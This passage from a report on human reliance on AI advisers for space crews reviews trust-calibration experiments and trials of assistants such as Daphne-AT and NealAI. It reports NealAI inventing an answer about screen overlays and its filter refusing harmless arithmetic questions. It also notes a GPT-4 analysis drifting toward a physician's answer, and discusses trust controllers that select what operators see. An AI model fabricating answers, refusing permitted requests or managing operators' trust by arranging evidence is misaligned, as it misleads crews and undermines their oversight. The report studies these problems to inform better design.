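| Changing who does what | Operators keep their skills and gather separate evidence | Extra work for a small crew | Could go either way |
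| Adjusting to the operator | A cue or extra information appears when trust seems wrong | The system must track the operator and estimate its own reliability | Could reduce it, but has had little testing |

### Thinking before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people reason before they can proceed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these designs. People made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

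When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people with a forcing design chose it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. The forcing group found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% for the explanation group and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing therefore removed a little under half of the harm done by the wrong suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

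Across all the questions, though, people with a forcing design were right 57% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with a forcing design found the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. If people behaved the same way with other AIs, forcing would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. This estimate is rough and counts all errors equally. Forcing could still be worthwhile with a more reliable adviser if following wrong advice did far more damage than rejecting good advice.

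Measures that reduce over-reliance can also lead professionals to reject correct advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine 40 X-ray images of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a diagnosis first took no extra time, but the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so rejecting its advice was often a mistake.

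Perhaps people defend a judgment once they have made it. A ship's AI assistant could avoid this by asking the engineer for a reading instead of a judgment. For example, it could require the motor current before it displays a diagnosis.

Results with language models are mixed. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 people answered questions before seeing GPT-4o's advice, which researchers had selected so that half of it was right. On questions from a law school admission test, people scored 36.0% alone and 46.1% after seeing the advice. They would have scored 50% by copying every answer from the model, and 62.1% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the model's. People who answer first evidently still often misjudge when to rely on the model.

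The researchers also tried withholding the model's final answer, so that people had to work it out from the reasoning. On the law questions, people then resisted wrong advice better but tended to follow correct advice less. A fixed reminder to verify the answer reduced both errors, but it did not improve reliance when the task was estimating quantities. People may also learn to ignore a reminder that never changes.

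When people review AI output, what they are prompted to think about may matter as much as whether they think. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. People who answered questions about a plan's assumptions over-relied least, but not significantly less than people who answered no questions. People who had to imagine changing a step over-relied most, although users rated that exercise as more helpful. *Who Does What?* (2026) also cites evidence that forcing functions can worsen automation bias.

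An operator's answer can also influence the AI's advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians a customised version of GPT-4 to help with written cases. Physicians who saw its analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. The researchers also found signs that the model's analysis drifted towards a physician's answer when it received one, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A ship's assistant should therefore store its diagnosis before it receives the engineer's.

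### Letting operators see the aid fail

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. After a warning that the aid could fail, all the students practised on ten faults. The aid worked perfectly during practice for half of them but missed two of the ten faults for the others, and the experimenters gave those students feedback to make sure they knew about the misses.

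In the test, the students handled 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned and saw misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings opened per minute before an alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

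The warned students learned about as much from one real miss as the others had learned from the training. On a ship, however, the first miss might kill someone, so it is better for it to happen in a simulator.

Practising with missed faults did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which students who had met wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more while the aid was silent. Training would therefore have to include a failure of each function: a missed fault, a wrong diagnosis, an outdated procedure and an old reading presented as new.

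Crews also need practice interpreting the readings they check. A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to disprove it.

Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They conclude that simple practice can't overcome complacency, and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. The spacecraft experiment conflicts with this less than it appears to, because the students who had only practice and a warning did badly, and those who saw failures made fewer errors of one kind but still made some.

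The size of the benefit is uncertain because the analysis included only 23 students. They were tested on the same day as the training, so the test can't show how long the benefit lasts. The experimenters did not measure whether training made students reject correct diagnoses. Crews who practice with an aid that misses two faults in ten could come to distrust it too much if it misses one in a thousand in service, so instructors should also tell them the real rate.

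### Changing who does what

Regular manual practice would slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Once a week, for example, the assistant could withhold its diagnosis of a minor fault until the engineer has made their own.

Practice takes time and can raise an engineer's confidence more than their skill, in which case they will overrule more good advice. Comparing each manual diagnosis with the actual fault would help prevent this.

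Adaptive automation moves tasks between person and machine during the work. The system estimates the operator's workload from signals such as heart rate, gaze and errors, and takes over or returns a task when the estimate leaves a target range. In principle, it could return tasks to an idle crew before their attention drifts.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested how adaptive automation should take over work. Twenty-four US Army aviators each completed four sessions of a computer task combining several jobs. When they could choose whether to hand a job over, their reliance was better calibrated than when the system took it automatically, and they wasted less effort monitoring jobs the automation was handling. Displays that explained the automation's state and reasons increased workload and did not significantly increase trust. Since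 excessive monitoring is a sign of under-reliance, the study offers less guidance on crews that have stopped checking the automation.

Another option is to change crew roles. The crew studies found that a second person who merely shares the monitoring may add little. It would probably work better for one member to collect evidence without having seen the assistant's answer, and to be accountable only for that evidence. For pump B, a colleague could measure the motor current at the power panel and call out the figure before either of them opened the diagnosis. The crew studies did not test this arrangement. It would also occupy half of a four-person crew, so it is better suited to actions that are hard to undo than to routine alarms.

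### Giving a cue when trust looks too high

The measures so far apply whether or not an operator is over-relying. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, instead infer over-trust from behaviour and respond to it. They reason that a person who gives a task to a machine expects the machine to do it better. If P(auto) is the machine's true chance of success and P(man) is the person's, then handing over a task when

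P(man) > P(auto)

is a sign of over-trust. Doing a task by hand when the machine would do it better is a sign of under-trust. A single choice might be a slip, so their software gives a cue only if the latest choice and at least one of the two before it show over-trust.

An experiment tested the method with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, people could let the drone judge the image or judge it themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather but 50% of the time after a storm began, while people's accuracy stayed above 80%. An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

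People who received no cue judged 15% of the images themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm, not a significant change. Among people who received the message "This choice might not be a good idea", the share rose from 17% to 63%. A warning triangle, a falling tone and a drone with cartoon eyes had smaller effects. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the written message worked best because it referred to the choice itself.

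In the storm, people with the written message were right 72% of the time, compared with 60% for people without a cue. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but a measure of how well people distinguished damaged from sound roads did improve. The 12-point gap is about what would be expected from replacing a drone that was right 50% of the time with people who were right more than 80% of the time.

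Every cue in the experiment followed signs of over-trust, so the results can't show whether the timing mattered. The same message might have worked as well at random moments. The experiment also tested only over-trust. The method requires an estimate of when the machine is worse than the person, and a system with a good estimate could often abstain, which would be simpler than warning someone who has just accepted its answer.

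Researchers have since tried to predict whether a cue will help. In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) trained a model on people's past choices to estimate how likely a person is to rely on an AI with and without a cue. Software compares both estimates with the AI's chance of success. Suppose a diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right, and the engineer has an 80% chance of relying on it without a cue and a 45% chance with one. The cue would shrink the mismatch from 40 points to 5, so the system should show it. If the engineer had a 42% chance of relying on the diagnosis without a cue, the cue would only be a distraction.

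The task was to read distorted letters, and the cue was the AI's confidence. People's decisions about when to use the AI got worse as the number of cues fell if the cues were shown at random, but stayed about as good if the cues were selected. The comparison is a little weaker because it was between separate batches of online participants. Fewer cues could still help a busy crew, since continually monitoring such information can raise workload, as *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* points out.

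### Feedback control of trust

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, went further and built controllers that keep a running estimate of a person's trust and workload. In their game, people search buildings that may contain gunmen. A scouting robot, right 70% of the time, recommends light or heavy armour. A search takes 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour costs another 20. The controller has four elements:

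- **Hidden states:** trust and workload, each either high or low.
- **Evidence:** whether the person follows the recommendation, which indicates trust, and how long they take to decide, which indicates workload.
- **Action:** the level of transparency. The robot can show its recommendation alone, add a sensor reading, or add the reading and seven thermal images.
- **Reward:** fewer seconds lost to bad decisions and slow responses, with an adjustable weight between the two.

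Engineers call this model a partially observable Markov decision process. After each choice, the controller updates its belief b about the person's state:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

Here s is the old state, s′ is the new state, a is the robot's recommendation and display together with the person's last experience of the robot, and o is what the person did. The sum predicts how trust will have changed, and the first factor corrects that prediction using the person's behaviour.

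Data from 196 people gave a new participant an 87% chance of starting with high trust. People with high trust follow the robot 97.9% of the time, and people with low trust reject its advice 99.7% of the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain recommendation and display leave a trusting person trusting 90% of the time and win over a distrustful one 30% of the time. The predicted chance of high trust is then

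0.87 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.30 = 0.82.

If the person rejects the advice, the chance falls to

(0.82 × 0.021) / (0.82 × 0.021 + 0.18 × 0.997) = 0.09.

If the person follows it, the chance rises above 99.9%. The controller then selects the display with the highest expected reward, weighting each state by its probability.

The controllers treat the two recommendations differently because of the reward. Gunmen are in half of the buildings, so following a "light armour" recommendation blindly takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while rejecting it takes 7. Following "heavy armour" takes 7 seconds and rejecting it takes 17. The controller that weights decisions and speed equally acts to raise trust when the robot recommends heavy armour. When the robot recommends light armour and trust is probably high, the same controller adds the sensor reading so that the person can catch a mistake.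 Versions that put more weight on decisions add the thermal images when trust is almost certainly high.

In tests with 197 people, the controllers' results fell between those of always showing the most information and always showing the least. Always showing the thermal images produced the best decisions but slower responses. The controllers could therefore trade some accuracy for speed, but a designer who cared only about accuracy would have done better to always show the thermal images.

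The controller's trust estimate mostly tracks whether people agree with the advice, because in this model high trust almost always means agreement and low trust disagreement. An engineer who rejects a diagnosis after measuring the motor current would look distrustful, even though they had good evidence against that one answer.

### Could managing trust become manipulation?

A system that manages its operator's trust may manipulate the operator by selecting what they see for its effect on that trust. In the armour game, for example, the controller with equal weights shows the least information when the previous recommendation was reliable, the person's workload is low and the robot now recommends heavy armour, because doing so is most likely to keep trust high. Fukuchi and Yamada describe a robot, built by Chen and others, whose software won people's trust by selecting an easier task to do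 first. The robot's success was real, but it could mislead people about how well the robot would do harder tasks.

One reply is that disclosure and a fixed aim answer the objection. The crew would know that the assistant tracks their choices, what it infers from them, and how it changes the display as a result. It would aim to help them follow good advice and reject bad advice, and nobody could change that aim to increase use of the product. On this view, the assistant resembles an instructor who gives more help to a struggling student.

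The reply works for some designs but not for others. A warning that the drone is right only half the time in a storm gives people a true and relevant reason to change their minds, and it would still be a good reason if they knew why the warning had appeared. Starting people on easy tasks, however, works partly because they don't realise that someone arranged the evidence. The design also has to aim for accurate reliance. Akash and colleagues rewarded their controllers for saving time, and in that game, trusting a 70%-accurate robot's advice to wear heavy armour saved time.

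Besides being told about the adjustments, the crew should therefore be able to turn them off and to open all the evidence at any time. The cues should correct distrust as readily as over-trust. Even a controller that isn't designed to deceive can mislead the crew if its estimate of the adviser's reliability is wrong. It might encourage them to trust a diagnosis based on a broken sensor, so it should never hide an independent reading.

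### Tests on professionals over long periods

None of these experiments followed trained professionals for months.

| Measure | Professionals tested | Length of the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking before seeing the advice | 19 veterinary radiologists; 70 physicians | 40 images; one hour |
| Training on failures | None, only engineering students | Two four-hour sessions |
| Adaptive automation | 24 Army aviators | Four sessions |
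| Cues and feedback controllers | None, only people recruited online | One short session |

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers that tried to match people's trust to a system's abilities. It found no field studies, and only eight of the 61 laboratory studies recruited experts. The search ended in November 2022, so the review missed most research on language models.

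Short tests could overstate the benefits of measures that work by interrupting people, because people may get used to the interruptions. An engineer might think carefully before entering a provisional diagnosis in the first week of a voyage, but by the sixth month might type "sensor" every time to make the assistant's answer appear.

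## What have trials of AI assistants for space crews shown?

Trials with space crews have shown that an AI assistant can help people deal with equipment faults and can answer many of their questions. They have shown much less about whether crews notice when the assistant is wrong. Some of the trials lasted several weeks and involved trained professionals, unlike most of the experiments on over-reliance.

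### Communication delay as a design constraint

A radio signal takes about 3 minutes to reach Mars when the planet is closest to Earth and about 22 minutes when it is farthest away. Suppose a fault leaves the crew T minutes to act, the signal takes d minutes each way, and specialists on Earth need g minutes to find an answer. Mission control can then help only if

T > 2d + g.

The crew with the failing pump has 20 minutes. If the specialists needed 10 of those minutes, they could help only while the signal took less than 5 minutes each way. When Mars is farthest from Earth, their answer would arrive 54 minutes after the alarm. Texas A&M Engineering also expects Mars crews to lose contact with mission control for days or weeks at a time.

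When a crew can't ask Earth in time, it loses more if the assistant abstains. The assistant should therefore abstain less as the ship gets farther from Earth and the communication delay grows. Designers could do this by tying the confidence threshold for answering to the current delay. The assistant also has to run on the ship's own computers, which limits the size of its model.

### Daphne-AT in the laboratory and the habitat

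A team at Texas A&M University led by the aerospace engineer Daniel Selva built Daphne-AT, a virtual assistant for handling faults in life-support equipment. It alerts the crew when a sensor reading leaves its normal range, then matches the pattern of abnormal readings to known faults, proposes causes and shows the procedures for fixing them. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues) reports that most of its answers come from a knowledge graph, a database of several hundred linked facts about components, faults and procedures.

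The team first tested Daphne-AT on 12 people with backgrounds in science or engineering, who worked in a virtual copy of a NASA habitat. Each person tried to resolve five faults with the assistant and five without it. Josan, Dutta and colleagues, in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, report these averages:

| | With Daphne-AT | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 |
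| Mental workload (lower is better) | 45.5 | 66.0 |
| Situation awareness | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The differences in faults resolved and workload were statistically significant. The difference in situation awareness, or how well participants felt they understood what was going on, was not quite significant. More than 70% of the participants considered Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy.

The next trials took place in the real habitat, the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) in Houston, where crews of four live for 45 days at a time. In the first mission, each crew member handled three faults with Daphne-AT and three without it. The crew then worked together on six harder faults, using the assistant for half of them. Selva and colleagues reported significant improvements in all their results up to that point, but over the whole series of missions, Daphne-AT had no significant effect on how long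 people took to resolve faults, according to Texas A&M Engineering.

Selva offered some possible reasons in an interview on the podcast This Week in Space (2025). The HERA crews were more experienced than the students in the laboratory and had weeks to learn the equipment. They also had a better alternative to Daphne-AT, a one-page emergency chart that matched patterns of readings to causes and procedures. Students working without the assistant had a manual of about ten pages. Selva suspects that a chart is good enough for simple or familiar faults and that an assistant is more useful for complex or unknown ones.

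If that is right, some of the benefit in the laboratory came from comparing Daphne-AT with a manual that was slow to use. A fair trial would compare an assistant with the best simple aid the crew could use instead.

Practical problems also arose in the habitat, according to *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022). Speech recognition worked much worse at HERA than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes, and crew members needed to talk to the assistant while their hands were busy. The team abandoned the conversational interface for that series of missions.

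A more basic weakness was that Daphne-AT couldn't use anything the crew told it. If the readings fitted both a clogged filter and a broken sensor, a crew member could inspect the filter, but the assistant couldn't use the result. The team therefore began work on a version that would ask for such an inspection and update its diagnosis using the result, which would be independent of the suspect sensor.

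### Did anyone make the assistant wrong?

In the first laboratory and habitat trials, Daphne-AT nearly always gave the right answer, and Selva's team didn't vary its accuracy. A participant who accepted every diagnosis without checking it would have done about as well as one who checked them all, and probably finished sooner. The trials therefore measured how much an accurate assistant helps, but not whether people's reliance on it was calibrated.

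The trust ratings have the same limitation. Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, reports average scores on a standard questionnaire. They were 30.7 in the laboratory, 26.0 for people working alone at HERA and 30.6 for people working in groups there. The gap between the laboratory score and the score for people working alone at HERA is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it may be due to chance. The group sessions came later and used harder faults, so the higher score there may have little to do with working in a group. A high score was appropriate anyway, because the assistant was nearly always right. Selva recalled that a couple of airline pilots were more reluctant than others to use the assistant, and that at least one of them was a mission commander who felt responsible for the outcome. With this version of Daphne-AT, their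 caution would count as under-reliance if it led them to reject its advice.

*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment by the same group, which assigned 30 people to an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person had one session with explanations and one without. Accuracy significantly affected people's performance, workload and confidence in their own answers, but not their trust in the assistant. Explanations raised trust, performance and situation awareness.

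This result is discouraging for calibration, because people with the least accurate assistant should have trusted it least. But it is not strong evidence that accuracy made no difference to trust. With about ten people per group, comparing two groups would probably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Selva also said in the interview that in later studies trust rose and fell as Daphne got diagnoses right or wrong. Both findings could be true if trust dipped after each error and then recovered, leaving similar averages across the groups.

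*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, which varied how certain the diagnosis was. People saw either likelihoods in words or numerical likelihoods with detailed justifications. They did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the numbers with justifications helped most in those cases. Because the numbers and justifications were shown together, we can't tell which of them helped.

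### How NealAI answered an astronaut's questions

In July 2025, an astronaut on the International Space Station commanded four robots in an imitation Martian landscape in Germany, with help from the chat assistant NealAI. Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues, in *NealAI*, describe how it used a small language model, running on computers beside the robots, to answer each question in four steps:

1. **Choose a source.** The model sorted the question into one of five classes: robot actions, remote control, the screen interface, the mission plan or general matters.
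2. **Retrieve facts.** Software fetched the text for that class. For a robot action, it worked out whether the robot could do it now and, if not, what had to happen first.
3. **Write the answer.** The model used the retrieved text and a general summary of what the selected robot could currently do.
4. **Filter.** The model read its answer again, without the question, and blocked it if it was outside the mission's subject matter.

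The developers tested NealAI on 387 questions, using simulated robots. One developer judged the answers and counted 76% as correct, meaning they contained the relevant facts and nothing made up. About 86% were correct when the model had chosen the right source, and 43% when it had chosen the wrong one. These figures imply that it chose the wrong source for roughly a quarter of the questions, and that those questions accounted for a little over half of the errors. The other errors occurred even though the model had chosen the right source.

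When the model chose the wrong source, it could often still answer questions about robot actions correctly, because the general summary listed the available actions. But only the interface source contained the description of the screen. When the model chose another source for an interface question, only 5% of its answers were correct. The scoring did not distinguish made-up answers from statements that the information was missing, so some of the other 95% may have been such statements.

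More information could also worsen the model's choices. Knestel and colleagues repeated the first step without details of the selected robot and its available actions.

| Type of question | Right source chosen, with robot details | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | 82% | 93% |
| Remote control | 71% | 90% |
| Mission plan | 89% | 97% |
| Screen interface | 74% | 92% |
| Robot actions | 74% | 48% |

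The details seem to have led the model to treat other questions as questions about robot actions. Leaving the details out improved the overall result by 6 percentage points, but it would have given worse results to a crew that mostly asked what its robots could do. An average would hide this difference, which is another reason to test each function separately.

### Grounding and refusal in the space station session

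Grounding means basing an assistant's answers on retrieved facts. On the space station, the astronaut asked NealAI, in their own words, five questions that the researchers had planned. With grounding, NealAI answered all five accurately. The results were more mixed when the astronaut then had a few minutes to ask anything.

NealAI correctly identified the two robots that resemble dogs, but wrongly named one of them, Bert, as the fastest. When the astronaut asked about Bert's speed, it replied that the information wasn't available. It gave a similar reply when asked which robot had the most cameras. The model therefore reported that speed information was missing when asked for it directly, but not when it compared the robots' speeds.

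The astronaut also asked how to realign the overlays on the screen. NealAI chose the wrong source and invented an answer. The filter let it through, presumably because an answer about overlays was relevant to the mission. Yet the filter blocked answers to some harmless arithmetic questions. It also blocked a follow-up question, "And how fast is that?", because NealAI kept no record of the conversation and couldn't identify what "that" referred to.

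The filter checked only for relevance, so it could not block a relevant but false answer. A better safeguard would check whether the retrieved text contained anything about overlays and decline to answer if it didn't. The display could also name the source of each answer. An astronaut who saw "Source: general mission description" under an answer about the screen would have had a reason to doubt it. If NealAI had been designed to quote the interface guide, it would have had no passage to show.

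Arithmetic questions need a different remedy, since a calculator could answer them reliably. In the developers' tests, the filter wrongly blocked only about 2% of questions. But those questions were all about the mission, so the tests don't show how often the filter would refuse a crew that wanted help with something else.

Afterwards, the astronaut rated NealAI on a scale from 0 to 6. The astronaut gave its information about the mission a 3 and its information about the interface a 4, even though it had answered the planned question about the mission correctly and invented the answer about overlays. One person's ratings after a short session can't establish a pattern, but they show why a satisfaction score is a poor substitute for checking the answers.

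### Harmony at the Mars Desert Research Station

*Human-AI Interaction in Space* (Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu, 2025) reports a trial of Harmony, a voice assistant, with seven volunteers at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah, where crews live as if they were on Mars. The volunteers used Harmony in one session before their two-week mission and three during it, for tasks that included treating a dislocated shoulder, purifying water and making pancakes from dried ingredients. The researchers had first built a version that ran on a local computer, but during the mission they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo because it gave faster and more relevant answers. The trial therefore didn't test how the assistant would work for a crew without an internet connection.

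The volunteers' average ratings of Harmony stayed positive on every scale, but their rating of how trustworthy its content was fell during the mission. Ratings on a separate scale called "trust" rose, but that scale measured whether people felt their data was safe. The fall may not have come from longer experience with the assistant, because each session during the mission had different tasks, and the later ones involved more fatigue and heavier equipment.

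On average, the volunteers had 65.6% confidence in Harmony's answers. That would be well calibrated if about two-thirds of the answers were right, but Hilgers and colleagues had the volunteers rate the answers' quality and did not check the answers for accuracy. The ratings give some cause for concern, because answers about purifying water received the lowest quality score, 1.9 out of 5, yet the second-highest average confidence of the 15 tasks, 69%. Volunteers could rephrase a question up to twice, so perhaps they were more confident in the answer they finally accepted. They also doubted the medical and water purification answers unless they had expertise in the subject, and a crew is most likely to consult an assistant on subjects in which nobody aboard is an expert.

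### NASA's medical assistant

NASA and Google announced a trial version of the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant in August 2025. It is meant to help a crew diagnose and treat illness when no doctor on Earth can answer in time. *NASA and Google test AI medical assistant for astronaut missions* repeats Google's statement that early results suggested reliable diagnoses might be possible from reported symptoms, but gives no accuracy figures.

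The first version depended on remote computers. *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts* (Tarre, 2026) reports that NASA's Johnson Space Center has since developed an offline version with the software company Red Hat. It can process images as well as text, and it runs on a ground-based twin of a computer aboard the space station. In late June 2026 it was still being tested on the ground, and the developers planned to demonstrate it to NASA's leadership before any decision about further use.

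The system is reported to run without a connection, but safe diagnosis and treatment are still goals. Even good accuracy figures would not show whether a crew member could recognise a wrong diagnosis. The physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice, and a ship's medical officer may have far less medical training.

### What small samples can and can't show

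Small trials can reveal failures, such as NealAI making up an answer during a real session with one astronaut, or echoes in one habitat making speech recognition fail. They can also detect a large benefit if each person works both with and without the assistant, as in the Daphne-AT laboratory study. They are much less able to rule out a benefit, so Daphne-AT may have helped experienced crews a little despite the HERA result.

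Measuring the rate of over-reliance requires far more people. If 16 crew members each received one wrong diagnosis and 8 followed it, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 25% to 75%. If none followed it, the true rate could still be as high as 21%. Giving each person more wrong diagnoses would help, but less than adding people, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

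Selva pointed out that everyone in these studies knew the emergencies weren't real, and having more participants wouldn't change that. People might check more carefully if their lives depended on it, or they might be too frightened to check at all.

Longer trials would show how reliance changes over time. Lopez-Francos and colleagues suggest following up their ammonia triage prototype with studies in habitats such as CHAPEA, where NASA simulates year-long missions to Mars. A year might be long enough for a crew to stop checking a dependable assistant, but the experimenters would find out only if they sometimes made the assistant give wrong advice.

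## How can reliance be specified, measured and tested?

Designers can specify reliance by writing down what operators should do with a system's output in each situation. To test it, they have to watch what operators do when the output is wrong as well as when it is right. The first Daphne-AT trials couldn't do this because the assistant was nearly always right.

### Why agreement rates mislead

A simple way to measure reliance is to count how often people end up with the same answer as the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for this "agreement fraction" and for the "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which people change to the AI's answer. Neither measure distinguishes following good advice from following bad advice.

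Suppose three engineers diagnose the same 100 simulated faults, each caused by either a failing pump or a broken flow sensor. For every fault, each engineer gives a first answer, sees the assistant's diagnosis and then gives a final answer. All three give the same first answers.

| First answer | Assistant's diagnosis | Faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 |
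| Wrong | Wrong | 15 |

The assistant is right 70 times, and the engineers are right 60 times on their own. Nobody changes an answer that the assistant has confirmed, so the engineers differ only on the 40 faults where the assistant disagreed with them.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed two rates for cases where a person's initial answer differs from the AI's. Relative AI reliance is how often people adopt the AI's right answer after starting with a wrong one. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own right answer after the AI gives a wrong one.

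| | Engineer A | Engineer B | Engineer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers that match the assistant's | 85% | 85% | 100% |
| Switched after disagreeing | 25 of 40 | 25 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Relative AI reliance | 20 of 25 (80%) | 12 of 25 (48%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 10 of 15 (67%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 0 of 15 (0%) |
| Final answers that are right | 75% | 59% | 70% |

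Engineers A and B have the same agreement and switch fractions, but the assistant raises A's accuracy by 15 points and lowers B's by one. Engineer C accepts all of the assistant's advice, so C has the highest agreement fraction but not the highest accuracy.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the first answer matched the AI's, because nobody can tell whose judgment the person relied on. On a ship, that would exclude some of the most dangerous errors, such as when one broken sensor misleads both the engineer and the assistant. A designer should therefore also report how often the final answer is right when the assistant is wrong. In the example, that is 10 times in 30 for A, 2 in 30 for B and none for C.

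Researchers haven't agreed on a standard measure of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten compared only the advice with the final answer, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two measured whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed. If someone starts out wrong and adopts the AI's right answer, the label is "appropriate reliance" under the first approach, "correct AI reliance" under the second and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third.

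### What the two rates show, and what they miss

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, while the others also saw which words had influenced it.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
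| Trust rating, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The highlighted words led people to adopt more correct answers, although the effect was only just statistically significant. Trust ratings barely changed, so a researcher who used only a questionnaire would have missed the effect.

Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But those people switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong and they had been right (28.1% of cases) as when it was right and they had been wrong (29.6%), so they were hardly distinguishing good advice from bad. With highlighted words, the figures were 30.5% and 38.9%, which is a little better. A high rate of self-reliance may mean only that people seldom change their minds, so a designer needs both rates to tell whether they can recognise wrong advice.

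Both rates also require a first answer, but asking for one is a forcing design, which can reduce over-reliance. A crew that must write down a diagnosis in the test, but not in service, may therefore over-rely less in the test than on the ship. Designers could ask only some crews for a first answer, then compare the two groups' final answers.

Neither rate measures whether the crew checked the system's advice. An engineer who rejects a wrong diagnosis after measuring the motor current gets the same score as one who rejects it out of stubbornness. Test software should therefore log which readings the crew opened, and when.

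### Relying the right amount at the wrong times

An operator can follow an AI as often as they should and still follow it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate this problem from over-reliance and under-reliance. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, then split the lost performance into two parts:

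reliance loss = R − Rₘ

discrimination loss = Rₘ − B

R is the best score anyone could achieve by choosing between the person's answer and the AI's, given the available evidence. Rₘ is the best score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did, and B is the person's actual score. (Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the most that combining the two sets of answers could gain.)

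Suppose the evidence in the pump example always shows whether the engineer or the assistant is right. An ideal engineer would then follow the assistant in 25 of the 40 disagreements and get 85 faults right. Engineers A and B also followed it 25 times, so neither has any reliance loss. Their losses, 10 points for A and 26 for B, come entirely from following it in the wrong cases. Engineer C loses 15 points by following it too often.

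The two kinds of loss need different remedies. Engineer C might improve after learning that the assistant is wrong three times in ten. That fact wouldn't help B, who already follows the assistant the right number of times and needs evidence about individual faults, such as the motor current.

Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations had not improved people's results, and Bansal's team suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their results very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, so making people more sceptical overall would have helped little.

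The split depends on a good estimate of R. When every case is different, software analyzing the data afterward can find a "best" choice for each case that nobody could have known at the time, which exaggerates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions.

Estimating R can also show that an experiment has little chance of success. In another study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, an AI was so much better than people at spotting fake reviews that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the people's answers. Designers can estimate R from pilot data before running a full trial.

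### Can a questionnaire replace watching behaviour?

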